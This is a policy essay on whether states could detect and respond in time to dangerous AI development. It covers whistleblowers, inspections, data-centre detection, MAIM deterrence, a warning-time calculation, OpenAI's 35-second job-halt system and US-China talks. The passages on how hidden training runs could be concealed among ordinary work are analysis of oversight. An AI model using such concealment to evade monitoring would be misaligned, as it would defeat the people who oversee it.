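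A good whistleblower programme would give staff a telephone number to call and let them read, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so that they would know if it was false. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to cut off contact. Paying whistleblowers can help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. After three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the three received $83 million in awards.

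Interviewees may not want to reveal anything, so inspectors ask many people about the same events and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Both sides would agree on a narrow set of questions beforehand to protect trade secrets.

Insiders and exiles have exposed some of the most serious secret weapons programmes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* how an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors who could have found it. These cases can't show how often insiders and exiles expose secret programmes, because the programmes that nobody exposed are missing from the record.

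Someone working on a hidden training programme might report it, and large AI models have many contributors. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 26%, or 5% with 50 carefully chosen people. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest for a secret government programme.

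*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts, in the commentary on its draft treaty, that whistleblowers would come forward, because governments would probably sign a strict treaty only if many people were already frightened of AI. This seems right for ordinary companies, but a secret programme would select people who believed in it and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know enough to report anything.

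Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden training programme without the other side's cooperation, but they have trouble convincing third parties of what they find. A government that publishes its evidence may expose its source, but if it withholds the evidence, others have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's violations. This arrangement would give a small country some protection against missed violations but very little against false accusations.

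### Visiting a suspect site

Inspectors eventually have to visit the sites that tips and images point to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection can begin at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse it. Inspectors would find it easier to recognise an AI data centre than a chemical or nuclear weapons site, because thousands of AI chips in racks are hard to mistake for anything else. They would then need the techniques for declared sites to find out what the chips had been used for.

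AI inspectors would have nothing like the environmental sampling that nuclear inspectors use. A data centre gives off heat while it runs, but training leaves no residue on the walls that identifies the model. If the inspectors arrive after the chips and records have gone, they may learn only that the building once had a large power supply and a lot of cooling.

A hidden training site is much easier to notice from a distance than a small hidden enrichment plant because it uses far more power. The centrifuge plant that Marvin Miller described could make enough uranium for a bomb each year with less than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 70 AI chips use. A 10,000-chip site draws 140 times that. However, this advantage shrinks every time training becomes more efficient, and inspectors who reach a training site have weaker evidence to find than they would at an enrichment plant.

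### Can a rival see superintelligence coming?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this kind of watching central to a theory of deterrence. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear doctrine. For the threat to work, each side must be able to see the other approaching superintelligence early enough to sabotage its project.

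Critics doubt that a hidden programme could be found. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, which may come from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might also mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. The article adds that a breakthrough could happen faster than spies can report it, that many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch, and that spying on a rival's progress is hard to tell from stealing its secrets. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the assumption that great powers would recognise the critical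 threshold in time.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines what should trigger sabotage of a rival's AI programme. Hendrycks had suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that developers approach this point gradually, so no single step clearly crosses it. Developers can't predict their own models' abilities well, and a foreign government has to judge those abilities from a distance. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections it doesn't know when to carry out the threat.

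Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered several of these points. They say that in most projections automated research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to notice. They add that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can find out what happens inside. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their theory. They also think a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it, as nuclear threats may deter attacks on the American power grid.

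The reply about data centres is persuasive for today's largest sites, which amateurs can find on a map. But a rival that finds one can only estimate how many chips it holds, not tell whether they are serving customers or automating research, so work towards superintelligence could take place at a site the rival already knows about. METR needed eleven weeks of inside access to establish that one willing company had roughly doubled its pace. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal comparable evidence from several companies and keep it up to date. The point that every race has poor visibility may be a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't improve that visibility.

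MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things a rival can observe, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. Searchers have a reasonable chance of finding those, at least while frontier training needs large sites. The drawbacks are that states would be threatening each other over buildings that mostly run ordinary AI services, and that everyone would give up some benefits of advanced AI to keep the line at something visible by satellite.

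## Would a warning come in time, and what would it cost to be watched?

A satellite image of a rival's new data centre is useful only if the government that receives it can still do something about what happens inside. The same goes for a rising test score or a tip from an engineer. Four steps have to fit within the warning time:

detection + confirmation + decision + response < warning time

### A six-month warning, and a three-month one

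Suppose a model passes an alert threshold 26 weeks before the developer's next model becomes dangerous. The durations below are invented but plausible for a government dealing with a developer on its own territory.

| Step | Illustrative duration | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the next scheduled test shows that the model has passed the alert threshold | 4 weeks | Week 4 |
| Confirmation: outside testers repeat the result and look for errors | 8 weeks | Week 12 |
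| Decision: officials agree on what to do | 4 weeks | Week 16 |
| Response: the developer installs safeguards, and others repair the software most at risk | 8 weeks | Week 24 |

The response ends two weeks before the capability arrives. But the four weeks for detection is an average for a developer that tests every two months. If the model passes the threshold just after a test, detection takes nearly nine weeks and the response ends almost three weeks late. With these figures, bad timing alone would make the response late about 30% of the time. Confirmation could also take longer than eight weeks, since METR spent eleven on its assessment at Anthropic, even with the company's help.

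If AI progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to 13 weeks, but testers and officials don't work any faster. The capability arrives while officials are still deciding, and the response ends 11 weeks late. Speeding up a single step can't solve this, because even if confirmation or the response took no time, the other three steps would take 16 weeks.

In an agreement between states, a late alarm may be worth very little. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) writes that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information, not a warning.

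### Thirty-five seconds and eighteen months

A company can carry out some responses to a warning very quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November for its research computers. Whenever a research job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the model can produce output for that job for at most 35 more seconds.

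Those 35 seconds start after a person or an automated monitor has decided to stop the job, so they don't include the time needed to detect and confirm a problem. Stopping a job also doesn't recover stolen weights or repair the software a model could attack. A halt gives a company time for the remaining work, provided nobody else is about to reach the same capability. OpenAI can also make larger decisions alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

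Governments need far longer to set up new powers. The sponsors of a large AI bill drafted in June 2026 split it into 11 bills because as many as eight House of Representatives committees might have had to consider it as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the science committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. One sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow".

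Diplomacy has been slower still. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that two years later these were the only ones between the two governments. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a first AI dialogue within the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The 28-month gap after Geneva was more than four times as long as the warning in the example.

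*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) concludes that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. But applying an existing rule takes much less time than writing a new one. Chemical weapons inspectors can start a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice because governments agreed the terms years ago. A government that waits for a warning before negotiating inspection terms will probably be too late.

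### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A state that accepts inspections gives up some security. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A rival needs enough access to judge whether a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two can reach an agreement only if

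access the rival needs ≤ access the inspected state can tolerate

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that a sensor that makes cheating easier to detect may also make espionage more effective, so a state may have more reason to refuse it.

How much access the rival needs, and how much harm that access does, depends partly on the technology. Daley reports that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply integrated.

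| Technology | Can an observer distinguish its uses? | How integrated is it with civilian life? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Yes; the sites are large, fixed and built for one purpose | Hardly at all |
| Biotechnology | Often not; a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | Deeply |
| AI compute | Large data centres are recognisable, but the purpose of the work inside isn't | Deeply; one cluster may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers |

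Daley places AI compute between the other two. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a field of missile silos, but checking the work inside is about as intrusive as inspecting a vaccine factory. Inspectors might ask for chip inventories, wiring plans and records of network traffic. From these they might learn how fast a country could assemble computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work. They might also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training, which is probably its most valuable commercial secret.

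The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) goes further and rejects the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that these methods were not designed for a general-purpose capability like AI. It also expects China to speed up while others slow down. The first objection is strong against an agreement to cap AI capability itself, but weaker against one that only requires both sides to report large training runs, because inspectors can count chips and large sites reasonably well.

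### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would have required inspectors to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven.

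Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert. A hypothetical calculation shows why seismology could not settle the matter. If there were 50 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. Inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but they would still not be certain of finding a test. A president would still have to judge whether a 55% chance was enough, because no formula could determine that.

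The two governments also disagreed on other points, including how inspections would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which they needed the visits.

Real technical doubts also gave opponents of a nuclear test ban useful arguments. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold. Negotiators would have to agree on how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and on how to add up a run spread over several companies. Opponents could present every imaginable way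 of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified. They could also point out that a compute threshold goes out of date, an argument that test-ban opponents lacked.

### Letting only the answer leave the site

In August 2026, Daley proposed separating what inspectors need to know from everything else. He imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before starting it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports based on those records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong.

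Only the compliance signal would leave the site. For example, the secretariat might learn that a data centre had done no undeclared work above the threshold, without learning what work it had done. The inspected state could also check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to rely on their promise to ignore its secrets. The sealed computers and hashing devices described earlier could do part of this job.

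Daley admits that it "remains conjecture" whether this can work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, which is far from testing a whole system under attack by an intelligence agency. Even very narrow reports reveal something when a rival combines them with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

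Some ways of protecting a laboratory's confidentiality shorten the warning. If a data centre sends a report whenever a large run begins, the dates alone reveal how often the laboratory trains new models. The data centre could hide the timing of runs by reporting once a month, whether or not anything has happened. But a run could then go unreported for up to a month, which is a third of the warning in the three-month example.

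Daley worries more that these problems reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage restricts its data, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. His proposal might slow this cycle, but he doesn't think it would end the cycle.

### Preparing for an ambiguous finding

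Many alarms will have an innocent explanation, so the parties can save time by agreeing in advance on which findings would count as a breach and which would only justify questions.

They can also agree to increase access in steps. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, found that inspectors working for international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. It suggests the same for AI, with continuous monitoring of compute as the main method and visits as a backup.

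In a hypothetical version, 5% of a data centre's compute goes unexplained for a month. The operator has three days to answer questions and another week to hand over detailed records. If the records don't settle the matter, inspectors arrive within two days. Refusing any of these steps is a breach. Confirmation might then take about two weeks instead of eight. If the parties had also agreed on the consequences, the decision might take one week instead of four. That would cut the total in the earlier example from 24 weeks to 15, which is still too long for a 13-week warning, so the developer would also have to prepare some safeguards before any alarm.

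Daley also wants the consequences to increase in steps, starting with measures such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. A mild first step makes it easier to act on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken response does less damage. But it may not deter a government that expects an enormous gain from cheating.

Joint trials can resolve some technical disputes before negotiators take fixed positions. The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, partly because the United States doubted that distant seismic stations could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. They agreed on detailed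 verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that year. Relations had also improved a great deal by then, so the experiments were only part of the reason.

An AI version could use a rented data centre with no secrets in it. One side would try to hide a training run among ordinary work, the other would try to find it, and both would record what the instruments revealed. Daley suggests that such trials could begin unofficially among laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists. He wants short cycles, because the scientific group that prepared the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban worked for two decades. He also wants the testers to agree on the cheating methods beforehand, disclose their funding, have others repeat their results and publish how uncertain those results are. These steps would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection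 each time an agreement came close.

### What happened after inspectors found violations

Clear evidence doesn't guarantee a response. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened after states broke nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can't impose heavy penalties themselves, so they rely largely on the UN Security Council and individual governments.

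The OPCW suspended Syria's membership privileges in 2021 after finding that it had violated the chemical weapons ban. The Security Council took no stronger action because Russia supported Syria and could veto any decision. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. It imposed sanctions, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote in November. Sanctions did help bring Iran to a nuclear deal, but the deal took effect 14 years after Iran's secret programme was exposed, and the United States left it two years later.

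This record is a bad sign for an AI agreement that relies on the Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, and the companies most likely to approach a dangerous capability first are in those two countries. Each country would have to impose the agreed consequences on the other directly, as Daley's suggestion about market access implies. Smaller countries could complain, but they would have little power to make either stop.

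### Who could receive a warning in December 2026?

An American company that saw a dangerous capability approaching could tell the government voluntarily, and a few arrangements now encourage it to. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, and undergo outside audits and board reviews. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

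The companies are still setting up the checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

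An auditor might notice an approaching capability well before the public does, but the auditor's client is the company. It is less clear whether the government would hear about it. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would cover only things that have already gone wrong, not a rising score on a hacking test.

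Bills in Congress would give the government much stronger powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the main proposals on 4 December. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would come late for a model already in internal use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs to developing them, such as compute.

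Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which is three times the longer warning in the example. The Secretary might therefore be able to stop a dangerous project before having the evaluators who could find one. Neither bill is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican supporter.

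The only planned route for a warning between the United States and China is a channel for AI incidents. The two presidents agreed to create it in September, along with a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing models before release.

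Officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The word "incident" also suggests something that has already happened, so neither government has clearly promised to warn the other about a capability that has not yet appeared.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. The clearest result, described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement has little to do with early warning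 and would be extremely hard for inspectors to check.

### A treaty, or only a warning

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect no US-Chinese treaty on the present course. In a 2026 interview with podcast host Liron Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because ratification takes a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He added that the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped doesn't exist today. The brothers do expect the two presidents to make a deal after an "AI Chernobyl", a disaster caused by AI. Their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They want the United States to prepare the means of enforcing a deal before such a disaster.

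There is some historical support for this view, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped bring about the test-ban treaty the following year. But waiting for a disaster means having no warning of the first dangerous capability, and a later one may arrive before anyone has built the instruments. Frightened governments would probably settle for whatever inspectors could already do, which is a good argument for holding joint trials now.

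Others who expect no treaty disagree about how far talks should go. The Center for American Progress wanted the United States and China to use their September dialogue to share their worries about losing control of advanced models. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* also favours talking, but says American negotiators must never accept binding commitments or verifiable metrics. It proposes following the example of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped in crises without limiting either side's weapons. A hotline can carry a warning quickly, but the government that receives it cannot check whether it is true or complete. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and to end in something other than a single arms-control treaty. It also finds that China has no body with clear authority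 to evaluate frontier AI risks, while several American agencies compete for the role.

Daley's agreement to declare large training runs falls between a hotline and a treaty that limits AI. Both sides would accept some monitoring so that neither surprised the other, but they could train models as powerful as they liked. Each government would decide alone how to respond to a warning, so neither would lose weeks negotiating a joint decision. A government that learned of a large run could start repairing vulnerable software while its rival's model was still in training. It could also speed up its own AI programme, which the agreement would not prevent.

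Such a bargain appeals only to governments that doubt a short lead would last. If the leader expects a lead of a few months to become permanent, it has a strong reason to keep its progress secret. Trump seemed to reason this way after the September summit, when he put the American lead at one to two years. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But if the gap is closer to the three months Raschka estimated for open-weight models, the United States would give up less by exchanging warnings than Trump suggested, and it would have more reason to want warnings from China.
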